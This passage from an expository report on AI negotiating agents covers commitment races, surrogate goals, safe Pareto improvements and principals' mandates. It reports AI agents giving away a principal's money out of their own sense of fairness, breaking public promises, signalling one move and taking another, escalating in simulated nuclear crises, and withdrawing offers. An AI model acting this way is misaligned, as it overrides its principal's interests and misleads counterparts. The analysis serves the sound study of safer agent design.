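The neutral AI also didn't have to choose a fairness norm, because the parties had already divided the money. That makes it a good addition to firm delegates, who can settle the price first and then let it look for improvements. But it can't help the two sides whose claims add up to 110, since they never reach a deal for it to improve. A neutral AI that proposed a price before the parties agreed on one would need a fairness norm, and each side would have a reason to argue about which norm it should use.

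### Fairness at the principal's expense

Suppose a risk-neutral delegate faces a counterpart with square-root utility and could get 66.7 of 100 units under Nash's rule. If it stops at 50 because it considers that fair, its principal loses 16.7 units. If it refuses an offer of 30 as insulting, its principal may lose all 30. In both cases the delegate is acting on its own sense of fairness with its principal's money, and an agent's duty of loyalty seems to forbid this unless the principal has agreed.

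This problem arises when a delegate gives up money it could have won honestly, only because it thinks the other side deserves it. A delegate that offers an equal split because the counterpart would probably reject anything less, or because its principal has to work with the counterpart for years, is doing its job well. The principal's consent also doesn't matter much when the issue is lying or harm to outsiders. A developer can forbid those whatever the principal wants, as long as it says so beforehand, just as a lawyer can refuse to mislead a court.

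A company that supplies agents to both buyers and sellers could make all the agents seek equal gains without disclosing it. The best argument for allowing this is that customers would have agreed if asked early enough. Customers who don't yet know which side they will be on, or how good their alternatives will be, might welcome the norm because fewer of their deals would fail. But that is a reason for the company to announce the norm and let customers choose. A hidden norm also prevents fewer failures, because a counterpart who doesn't know about it can't take it into account.

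The neutral AI avoids the problem by telling both sides that it works for both. Even so, legal scholars disagree about whether a company's software can owe loyalty to its users. According to Yang and Nyarko, some argue that a company's duty to its shareholders conflicts with any duty to its users, while others reply that the law has long dealt with people who serve several principals at once. That reply doesn't apply to a delegate that secretly balances both sides' interests, because only one side appointed it, and that side expects the delegate to favor it.

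Asking principals for consent may sacrifice less fairness than developers fear, because de Melo and colleagues' participants often chose the fairer option when they planned ahead. The developer should ask the principal separately how much the agent may give up to treat the other side fairly and which offers it should refuse even though they beat having no deal. Until the principal answers, the agent should concede nothing purely out of generosity, and it should check with the principal before refusing a final offer as unfair. If there is no time to ask, it should accept an offer above the reservation value if it can't get a better one.

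## Setting what the agent may commit to

An agent that knows what it wants can also make itself unable to accept less. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that bargainers can win concessions by giving up some of their own options, provided the other side sees them do it. Suppose an agent signs a contract with a third party under which its principal forfeits 80 units if the agent accepts less than 70 out of 100. Accepting 69 would leave the principal 11 units worse off than no deal. A counterpart who has read the contract and is still free to choose does best to take the remaining 30.

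If the counterpart has signed one too, the talks fail even though both principals would rather have settled.

### The clash game

Suppose each side decides whether to commit to 70 units or stay flexible, without knowing the other's decision. If both commit, a strike or lawsuit follows and each side loses 40. These numbers measure what each outcome is worth to a side, with that side's attitude to risk already included.

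| | Counterpart stays flexible | Counterpart commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate stays flexible** | 50 each | Delegate 30, counterpart 70 |
| **Delegate commits** | Delegate 70, counterpart 30 | −40 each |

If the other side commits with probability *p*, committing is worth 70 − 110*p* on average and staying flexible is worth 50 − 20*p*. These are equal when *p* is 2/9, so in the symmetric equilibrium each side commits 2/9 of the time, and neither could do better by changing only its own behavior. They clash in 4 cases out of 81, or about 5%, and each averages 45.6 units instead of the 50 it would get if nobody could commit.

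Now suppose that both sides value a clash at −200, because it would do more damage or because they are more averse to it. The probability of committing falls to 0.08 and clashes fall to 0.6%. Each side's average rises to 48.4 even though a clash is worse, because they risk one much less often.

This protection depends on both sides being cautious. Suppose only the delegate values a clash at −200, while the counterpart knows this and still values it at −40. If the counterpart expects the delegate to commit 8% of the time, it averages 61.2 by committing and 48.4 by staying flexible. It therefore commits, and the delegate's best reply is to accept 30.

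The unequal game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomize, but strangely, the cautious delegate would commit more often (22% of the time) than its bolder counterpart (8%). This is because each side's probability has to keep the other indifferent between committing and not. A real counterpart is more likely to assume that a cautious delegate will give way. Even a counterpart that also values a clash at −200 would commit if it were sure of this, since it would get 70 instead of 50.

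### Commitment races

If committing helps only when the other side has not already committed, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences are both "bullies", who make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and "cowards", who give in to commitments the other side has already made. Each side therefore gains by committing early, before it has thought carefully or learned what the other has done.

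A commitment can influence another agent only if that agent learns of it while still free to respond, so when the commitment was made matters less than whether the other agent knows about it in time. Two agents can each commit before learning of the other's commitment, and discover only afterward that the two conflict.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up at war. The disagreement need not be large. When a risk-neutral side divides 100 units with a side whose utility is the square root of its share, the two solutions differ by less than 5 units.

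One objection is that an intelligent AI would foresee this and commit to something better. Kokotajlo replies that the AI is under pressure to commit before it is wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas software can do so by changing its code, and that an AI may have less reason to worry about its reputation. But he says he holds these claims weakly, and the argument is weaker for ordinary commerce. A firm that deals with the same suppliers every month has a reputation to protect, and its contracts usually take longer to sign than to check. The danger is greatest when the parties meet only once, can bind themselves quickly and are slow to verify each other's commitments.

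Making commitments revocable does not necessarily help. In the case from the opening section, where two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60%, each could promise to back down if the other has made an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that each may fear the other will exploit this promise by demanding more, and may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment.

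### Programs that respond to each other

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) gives a more general account with two phases. In the first, each AI can partly bind itself, for example by promising never to accept less than half or by handing its later decisions to a successor with particular goals. It can also spend the time thinking, or choose whether to learn about the other side's commitments.

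An AI may have a reason to refuse to learn what the other side demands. Suppose Alice is still working out her strategy and Bob is considering an extreme demand. His demand can benefit him only if Alice learns of it and gives way, so she might try to deter him by showing that she isn't listening. Bob can also refuse to listen, and then they may clash without either having influenced the other.

The second phase starts once each side knows which single *program*, or bargaining procedure, the other has committed to. The programs then set each side's demand, and each program can take the other as an input. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. If the demands are compatible, the sides divide the resource. If not, each side does what its program specifies for a breakdown, such as walking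 away or fighting.

DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the two sides reach an equilibrium. The 5% clash rate in the game above requires each side to know how often the other commits, so without that assumption it is a benchmark and not a forecast. DiGiovanni's model does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that nobody has private information, and neither is true of negotiating agents today.

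Such programs allow *conditional commitments*. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can follow the instruction "cooperate if your instruction is the same as mine, and otherwise defect". If both agents use it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another instruction. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided, unconditional commitment can achieve this. But conditional commitments may require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which is often impractical.

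Conditional commitments help less in the clash game, where the sides also have to choose a division. "I will accept half if you will" works only if both think half is fair. A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested making the penalty for incompatible demands proportionate. Each side would destroy whatever the other took beyond its allowance, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share fell short of its demand. Two demands of 51 would then leave each side with 47. By the same formula, two demands of 60 would leave each with 20, so the sides would lose little from a small disagreement and much more from a large one. The rule requires that each side be able to destroy part of what the other receives, which few commercial negotiations allow.

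### Replacing the clash with something harmless

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts more than itself. If both commissions send an army to claim the desert, the countries go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. If only one commission sends an army, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each country gets 1.

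The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to send only the country's leader if they decide to claim the desert. If both leaders turn up, there is no war and each country gets 1. But each commission must treat this standoff as if it were worth −3, the same as the war.

The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands and win or lose the same disputes. The only change is that the standoff replaces the war. Treating the standoff as a war preserves each side's bargaining position. If the commissions instead used its true value, both would always claim the desert, and a country that would have won 2 would get only 1.

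The clash game shows how much this instruction matters. Suppose the two sides find a substitute for the strike that leaves each with 0 instead of −40.

| Real result of a clash | Value the delegates give it | Chance that each side commits | Clashes | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −40 | 22% | 4.9% | 45.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 16% | 42.0 |
| 0 | −40 | 22% | 4.9% | 47.5 |

If the delegates know that a clash has become harmless and bargain accordingly, they commit so much more often that both sides end up worse off than with the strike. If they bargain as if nothing had changed, both sides gain. (The table uses the symmetric equilibrium, but the improvement in the last row holds for any behavior that stays the same when the strike is replaced.)

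In the desert example, each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5 to a neighbor with an army.

One side can sometimes do something similar without the other's agreement by giving its agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra concern whose only purpose is to divert threats from what the principal cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

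For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can make his agent care just as much about the rival burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same as the ads and is equally likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing. Since the rival has no reason to prefer one threat to the other, Bob may also want the agent to resist the original threat slightly more, so that the rival prefers to threaten to burn the money.

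Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally damaging threat to burn money, and sampled 20 responses to each. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both kinds of threat.

Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on examples or splitting the task into three separate prompts. With separate prompts, the model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Knowing that the original threat is harmless therefore can't influence the response. This method also had the fewest side effects, because the model treats everything else exactly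 as before. The models are old, but the separation of steps doesn't depend on which model performs them.

### What these schemes depend on

The other side has to believe that the delegate has the altered goal. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) say that this seems to require a high degree of transparency into how the delegate decides. They propose promises that anyone can check afterward, so that courts or the parties' reputations can enforce them.

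In the paper's example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. If both only announce a claim, they share control and each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each loses 10. The countries could instead write "navy" or "announce" on slips of paper and promise to carry out a lottery that depends on the slips. The lotteries turn every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so 5 stays the same, 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and −10 becomes −4. The lottery that gives −4 still leads to a real war half of the time. (The paper's table gives −5.5 instead of −4, which doesn't fit its own formula but is still an improvement on −10.)

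The extra value comes from outcomes in which one country takes the whole seaway, including parts that neither would normally claim. The clash game has no such extra value, because its deals already share out all 100 units. A lottery over the same outcomes therefore cannot improve the clash while keeping every result at least as good for both sides. In that game the delegates do need altered goals, and somebody has to verify them.

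Making a clash less harmful also tempts principals to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate after a clash if both sides have agreed to do so. Under certain assumptions, each side prefers to use such a program, and nobody is worse off than if they had conceded everything the other side demanded. In the clash game, that would guarantee each side at least 30. But if the guarantee were exactly 30 and both sides knew it when they chose their demands, committing could never leave them worse off. Both would commit and get 30, well below the 45.6 they average without the scheme.

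DiGiovanni's research agenda therefore proposes that an agent should make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the scheme. A stricter version also requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse to take part. For example, an agent might demand 60% from everybody because it expects most counterparts to take part, when it would otherwise have demanded 50%. This meets the first condition but not the stricter one. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

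Timing matters for the same reason. If a principal fixes the agent's demands and adds the surrogate goal afterward, the principal chose those demands knowing that any clash would be harmless. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. The two sides may also insist on different improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over.

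A more basic problem is that current language models may not behave as the scheme requires. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates ignore options that are clearly worse than others, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio tests, some models changed their choices when a worse option was added or the question was reworded. Such a model may treat the leaders' standoff differently from the war even if its instructions say that they are equally bad. The scheme would then still prevent wars, but it could shift the terms toward one side.

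### Threats in simulated crises

Several recent experiments put language models in situations where commitments and threats matter. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the largest simulation of bargaining under nuclear threat. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

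The models did what they had signaled about 70% of the time. Claude did so 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but usually went further than it had announced once the conflict became serious. Threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to the use of weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

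GPT-5.2's results illustrate the danger of being the only cautious side. In games without a deadline, it signaled and acted with restraint, its opponents learned to predict this, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another. Because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, he can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios.

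These were contests for territory with a winner and a loser, so a settlement created no surplus to share, and some leaders' prompts described the opportunity as one that might not come again. The games therefore rewarded escalation more than most negotiations do. The models' refusal to concede is still worrying for anyone who expects a model to back down as a last resort.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each period, each agent attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking while the other side does nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other side attacks. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 80 games under each set of conditions.

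| Conditions | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know that there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send non-binding messages | 42.5% |

Chupilkin credits the improvement in the last row to signaling and reciprocity, but the timing makes this doubtful. Nearly all the attacks, with or without messages, came in the first period, and agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second. Expecting to talk, or writing a reassuring message, seems to have restrained them more than anything the other side wrote.

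*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a better design for this question, revealing both messages before either agent acts. It covers 100 ten-round pairs for each combination of model, game and setting, and one of its games ranks the outcomes in the same order as the clash game. It concludes that cheap talk stabilizes how the agents interact, which supports letting agents talk before they choose. But talking does not bind an agent, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises when it benefits them.

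Models are also inconsistent about threats. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios. They varied the country and wording and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Each model answered every prompt five times with the options in random order, and all five answers were the same on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

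These were multiple-choice recommendations, not negotiations, but a principal who lets a model decide whether to make a threat may get a different decision each time the model runs.

### What the principal has to decide

Most commitments are harmless and useful. A counterpart needs to know that the agent's promises about price, delivery and payment will hold, so an agent that can't bind its principal to anything can't close a deal. The table separates the harmless commitments from those that could cause a clash.

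| Commitment | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| To carry out an agreed deal | Allow, within stated limits |
| To keep an offer open until a certain date | Allow |
| To make a final offer and walk away if refused | Allow if breakdown costs little; otherwise require approval |
| To accept no less than a fixed share, with no way back | Require approval, after checking what the counterpart has committed to |
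| To cause harm if the talks fail | Forbid, or reserve for the principal |
| To follow a surrogate goal or a conditional program | Require approval and a way for the counterpart to verify it |

The opening section's calculation for locking in a demand also helps to decide where approval should start. In general, committing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side has also committed is below

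gain ÷ (gain + loss),

where the gain is what committing adds if the other side is flexible, and the loss is what it costs, compared with giving way, if the other side has committed. In the clash game these are 20 and 70, which gives 22%. With a clash at −200 the limit is 8%, and at −2,000 it is about 1%. Nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably for an unfamiliar counterpart, so in disputes where a clash would be a disaster, the agent should have no power to make irreversible demands.

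Requiring approval also helps in bargaining, because an agent that truthfully says it has no authority to go below 50 is making a mild commitment that the principal can still reverse before the talks collapse. Audits have to catch agents that invent such limits. The mandate should also say what the agent does when it can't reach the principal. The safest default is to make no new commitments until it can ask.

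Threats from the counterpart need their own rule. Suppose counterparts can demand 20 units and cause 60 units of harm if the agent refuses. If they know the agent gives in, they will all make the threat, and the principal loses 20 each time. If they know it never gives in, most have no reason to threaten, but some fraction *f* may do so anyway and carry out the threat. The principal then loses 60*f* on average, so refusing is the better policy for a risk-neutral principal if *f* is below one-third. For a square-root principal with 100 units in the bank, the limit is about 29%.

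That reasoning suits a firm that faces many small threats and can make its policy known. In a single dispute with catastrophic stakes, the counterpart may have already committed to the threat without knowing the policy, and a rigid refusal then only guarantees the harm. In such a dispute, the agent should pass the threat to its principal, keep talking and avoid making a threat of its own, because threats in Payne's simulation led to escalation much more often than to retreat.

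The agent should also check whether a threat would hurt its principal at all. In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so they had to instruct the models not to give in to pointless ones. A typical pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

In the clash game, a bluff that works does at least as well as a real commitment, which seems to favor letting agents bluff. An agent that falsely claims to have committed gets 70 from a flexible counterpart who believes it. If the counterpart is truly committed, the bluffer can back down and get 30 instead of −40. But every agent would therefore make the same claim, and a sensible counterpart would ask for proof. If a company runs many copies of one agent, a single exposed bluff also casts doubt on what all the others say.

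The mandate can let the agent keep its reservation value private and decline to answer questions, but forbid it to announce commitments or threats that it would not carry out. This matters because, in high-stakes talks, the principal may need the other side to believe a genuine warning. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly signaled stronger action than it took. Gemini cited this pattern when predicting that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign on that turn, and one of the simulation's random accidents escalated it to all-out war.

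## Writing the principal's attitude into the agent

A principal who has settled these questions still has to convey the answers to the agent, and most people try to do this by describing a negotiating style. In the interviews before Anthropic's market, one employee said that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", and another wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Employees also gave asking prices and minimum prices, so the agents knew which terms were good and which unacceptable. But an agent can't tell from either remark what chance of losing a sale to accept for another ten dollars.

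### Asking the principal

The interview should start with what the principal will have if the talks fail. Suppose a firm is selling a used machine. Another buyer would pay 220, but a failed sale would cost 20 in storage and delay, so walking away is worth 200, which is the seller's reservation price. If the present buyer would pay up to 300, the two sides have 100 to divide, and it is simplest to measure each outcome by how far it is above 200. Subtracting the cost of a failed sale once, in the reservation price, keeps the agent from counting it again by being more cautious.

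Three more answers are enough to draw the seller's utility curve. The interviewer assigns a utility of 0 to no deal and 1 to the full 100 units, then asks which sure amount the seller would value as highly as each of three gambles. The second and third gambles use the answer to the first.

| Gamble (even chances) | Utility of the answer | Square-root seller | Seller with constant absolute risk aversion |
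|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or no deal | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 or no deal | 0.25 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| 100 or 25 | 0.75 | 56.3 | 47.3 |

The answers and the two endpoints together give five points on the curve, and the agent can interpolate between them without assuming a formula. One question is too few, because both sellers in the table give the same first answer but differ by 9 units on the third.

The interviewer can use a fourth question to check the earlier answers. An even chance of the second and third answers has an average utility of 0.50, so the seller should value it at 25 again. If the seller says 40, the interviewer should ask which earlier answer feels wrong.

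Few people can name a certainty equivalent on request, but most can say whether they would take 50 for sure instead of a gamble. If the interviewer halves the range after each reply, five choices locate the certainty equivalent to within about 3 units, and the whole curve takes 15 choices. The interviewer doesn't need to know the seller's bank balance, because the answers reflect it. The answers apply only to deals of roughly this size. If a deal could turn out worse than no deal, the questions have to start from that worse result.

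The seller's answers will be rough, but often that doesn't matter. Suppose the seller wavers between 20 and 30 on the first question. If the utility curve is some power of the amount, as the square root is, the highest acceptable chance of breakdown for holding out for 60 instead of 40 is between 16% and 21%. An agent that estimates the chance at 10% or at 30% can decide without a more exact answer. The agent's estimate is usually much less precise than that range, so there is little point in pressing the seller for exact figures.

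The last thing to settle is when the agent must ask the seller. If an interruption is as bad for the seller as losing 1 unit, and the agent misjudges the seller's wishes one time in ten, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would lose the seller more than 10 units.

### A sample mandate

For the square-root seller, the answers could become the following mandate. All amounts are units above no deal.

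1. No deal is worth 0 to the seller, with the cost of failure already counted. Accept nothing worth less.
2. Open at 70, which is the most the seller considers fair to a buyer it hopes to keep. Aim for 50.
3. Score a result of *x* units as √*x* and no deal as 0. If the buyer offers *a*, hold out for *b* only if you put the chance of losing the deal below 1 − √(*a*/*b*). For 40 and 60, the limit is 18%.
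4. If the value of the terms is uncertain, average the scores of the possible results. Treat an even chance of 100 or nothing as 25.
5. Concede nothing purely out of generosity.
6. You may sign a deal within these limits and keep an offer open for up to seven days. Make no threats or irreversible demands, and do not claim commitments that do not exist.
7. Ask the seller before you walk away or refuse a final offer, and whenever a wrong guess about the seller's wishes could cost more than 10 units. If the seller can't answer in time, accept a final offer that is better than no deal.
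8. Keep these instructions private.

Two equally cautious sides would settle on the target of 50 under Nash's rule, but an agent with better information about the buyer should change that target. The third rule assumes that the buyer can't see how cautious the agent is. If the buyer can, a bolder agent might serve the seller better.

### What a line in the prompt achieves

A developer can give an agent a risk attitude through a line in the prompt, a worked utility function like the one above, fine-tuning, or a separate program that sets the numbers while the model writes the messages. A prompt line is the cheapest and most studied option, but the studies' results seem to conflict.

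After its market closed, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had asked for it got roughly $6 more per item. But they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and after the researchers adjusted for that, only about $1 of the difference remained, which could be chance. Buyers who had asked for it paid, if anything, 56 cents more than other buyers. The choice of model clearly mattered. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Claude Opus 4.5 represented the seller instead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. The median price in the market was $12.

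This is weaker evidence against instructions than it first appears. Participants were randomly assigned a model but chose their own instructions. The reported p-values are also consistent with aggressive instructions saving buyers up to about $3, more than the better model saved them. The agents could follow directions about style. One participant asked for a cowboy down on his luck, and his agent played the part in every post.

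The higher asking prices may have had the effect that the adjectives lacked, although people with better things to sell would also ask for more. In the supply-chain experiment, too, stating the agent's patience as a number in the prompt changed how the two sides divided the surplus.

The effect of an instruction also depends on where the model starts. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* found that telling models to be risk-averse hardly changed the reserve prices they set as sellers in an auction. They had little room to go lower, because without any instruction about risk the two Claude models already asked for about 15 out of 100 and GPT-4o for 2. A risk-neutral seller who faces a single bidder should ask for 42, and the square-root principal for 22, even when the bidder comes from the less generous of the study's two groups.

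A second task makes it less likely that the models ignored the instruction. They played newspaper vendors who had to order stock before they knew the demand. By default they ordered close to the most profitable quantity, and the risk-averse instruction lowered their orders. However, that prompt told the model that it preferred to "under-order", so it specified an action as well as an attitude.

When a prompt names only an attitude, the model has to decide what to be cautious about, and it can choose the wrong risk. The auction in *Engineering Simplicity* is an example. Bidding an item's true value is best there whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, because the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding less never lowers the price a winner pays, and can only lose auctions the bidder would have been glad to win.

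The researchers told four models that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. This is mild caution compared with the square-root principal, who would pay $2.50. On items worth up to $49, the average distance between bid and value rose from $3.20 to $4.71, mostly because the models bid too low. Risk came up in 99% of their written plans, up from 29%. Most likely, the models bid low to avoid overpaying, even though bidding full value already rules that out, and so increased the risk of losing the item. In a negotiation, a buyer's agent told to "be careful" could likewise haggle over the price until the seller leaves.

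Explaining the consequences worked better than describing a personality. When the prompt explained what happens if a bid wins and if it loses, the average error fell to $1.29. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but newer ones, including GPT-5, bid almost exactly their value without help. Still, there is no harm in stating in a mandate that a refused buyer may leave, and that the seller then gets 0.

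Prompts about emotions have had the largest effects so far. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had five models haggle over 350 real products and gave each buyer and seller one of six emotional states.

| Buyer's emotion | Talks that ended in a deal | Average discount in those deals |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | none |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% |
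| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% |

Sellers lowered their prices fastest for angry buyers, by about 13% of the retail price per round, but those buyers usually rejected the offers. Fearful buyers got the best discounts but closed very few deals. Their instructions were to "protect margins cautiously" and avoid risky concessions, so they were cautious about terms but in effect took a high risk of ending with no deal. Results were similar when the prompt contained only the name of the emotion.

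The deal rates understate how well the agents did, because in half of the talks the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost and no acceptable price existed. Even so, neutral buyers closed only about 30% of the deals that were possible. The models tested were mostly old, and included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. When agents miss this many deals, a cheerful prompt has a lot of room to help. Most models in TERMS-Bench miss so few deals that the same prompt could add little, though an angry one might still lower their deal rate.

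The studies conflict less than they appear to. Instructions had large effects when they named an action or when agents were failing often, and small ones when the model already behaved as instructed. In Anthropic's market, the agents also had price limits and many other people to trade with, so tone probably had less influence. A principal who relies on a prompt should therefore name the risk, give a number and say what to do, as the third rule of the sample mandate does.

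### Letting a program set the numbers

A worked utility function removes ambiguity about the principal's risk attitude, but the model still has to do the arithmetic, estimate the chance of breakdown and resist a persuasive counterpart. Fine-tuning can train the attitude into the model. Buchanan and Foster came very close to their target attitudes this way, though only on portfolio choices. Because each attitude needs its own trained version, fine-tuning would suit a firm with one stable policy better than a service whose clients have different attitudes.

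The remaining option takes the decision away from the language model. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, describe a system for freight brokers, who haggle with trucking companies over thousands of loads a day. A formula sets every price, and a language model, if the broker uses one, only puts the price into words. The broker starts from a minimum rate and raises its offer toward a target over ten rounds. In round *t* it offers

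minimum + (*t*/10)^(1/*β*) × (target − minimum),

where *β* is a constant *c* divided by the percentage gap between the minimum and the target. With *c* set to 3 and a gap of 1%, *β* is 3, and the broker has made 79% of its planned concessions by round five. With a gap of 7.5%, *β* is 0.4 and the figure is 18%. The broker therefore settles quickly when there is little to gain and holds out when there is more.

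The constant *c* controls the risk that a negotiation breaks down. Nguyen and colleagues ran 21,000 simulated negotiations at each value of *c*. The next table gives savings as a share of the range between the broker's lowest and highest acceptable rates. The last two columns are calculated as if every completed deal saved the average amount and a failed deal were worth nothing.

| *c* | Talks that ended in a deal | Saving in completed deals | Average saving over all talks | Certainty equivalent for a square-root broker |
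|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 77.5% | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 69.0% | 44.9% | 29.2% |
| 6 | 67.3% | 64.2% | 43.2% | 29.1% |

The choice of setting makes little difference to a risk-neutral broker. A cautious broker does noticeably worse with the boldest setting, but has no reason to go beyond 3. A principal could choose from a table like this without seeing a utility function.

The system also handles changes to its target during talks. If fuel prices jump, for example, a new curve could put the next offer below the last one, which the trucking company would take as bad faith. To avoid this, the program finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there. If it has already offered more than the new target, it keeps that offer. The program never withdrew an offer, while a language model that set its own prices did so 2.6 times per negotiation,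 although it had not been instructed to avoid this.

That model, the open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, closed 69.6% of its deals and saved 64.2% of the range in each. In the same trials the formula closed 64.4% and saved 69.0%, so the average savings over all talks were almost identical. But the two had different instructions. The model's prompt included a warning that losing a load costs more than paying slightly more, and an instruction to concede faster near the deadline. Against the most stubborn type of trucking company, the model closed 33% of deals and the formula only 4%, because the formula's offers follow a schedule and don't react to the other side.

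The formula's main advantage is control. The other side's messages never reach the part of the system that sets the price, so flattery and hidden instructions can't change an offer. An auditor can recalculate every offer. A developer could also withhold the reservation value from the model that writes the messages, so that the model couldn't reveal it.

The loads in these experiments were all synthetic, and price was the only issue. When Nguyen and colleagues had language models play the trucking companies, the broker's messages came from templates, so that test didn't measure how well a model would word them. A contract with ten terms is much harder to reduce to a formula, because somebody has to decide how many units each week of delay or year of warranty is worth. But for a negotiation mainly about price, a program that contains the principal's curve is the most reliable way to give an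 agent the principal's attitude to risk. In more complicated talks, the model could propose packages, and the program could score them and block any that fall outside the mandate.

### Who writes the mandate

If prompts can change an agent's conduct, so can differences between the people who write them. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 of surplus. Each person wrote a playbook for both roles, could test it in simulation as often as they liked, and earned a bonus proportional to the surplus obtained with it. Everyone therefore had the same goal, and personal tastes, including risk aversion, should not have affected the results.

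The results still varied widely, with many talks ending in an even split and many in no deal. The prompt writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63%. The accompanying paper, *Agentic Interactions* (2026), reports that gender and personality helped predict outcomes even though the agents never received this information. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The paper calls skill at getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and warns that it could become a new source of inequality.

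An employee who drafts a mandate for a firm's agent may put some of their own temperament into it, so two employees with the same brief may produce quite different agents.

Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, which is almost the reverse of the result in Anthropic's market. Anthropic acknowledges the discrepancy. One possible reason for it is that Claude interviewed everybody in Anthropic's market and the system prompts came from those interviews, whereas the car traders wrote whole strategies themselves. A standard interview may even out differences in prompt-writing skill. If so, a fixed set of questions like the ones above would most help the principals who are worst at writing prompts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

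### Who approves the offers

Many principals would rather approve each move than trust an agent with a mandate. Zhu and colleagues asked 243 participants which kind of help they would choose if they played the bargaining games again. The largest group, 44%, chose an advisor, which suggests a move that the person can accept or change. Only 19% chose a delegate, which moves on its own and can't be overruled. Another 15% chose a coach, which comments on the person's own plan, and 21% chose no AI.

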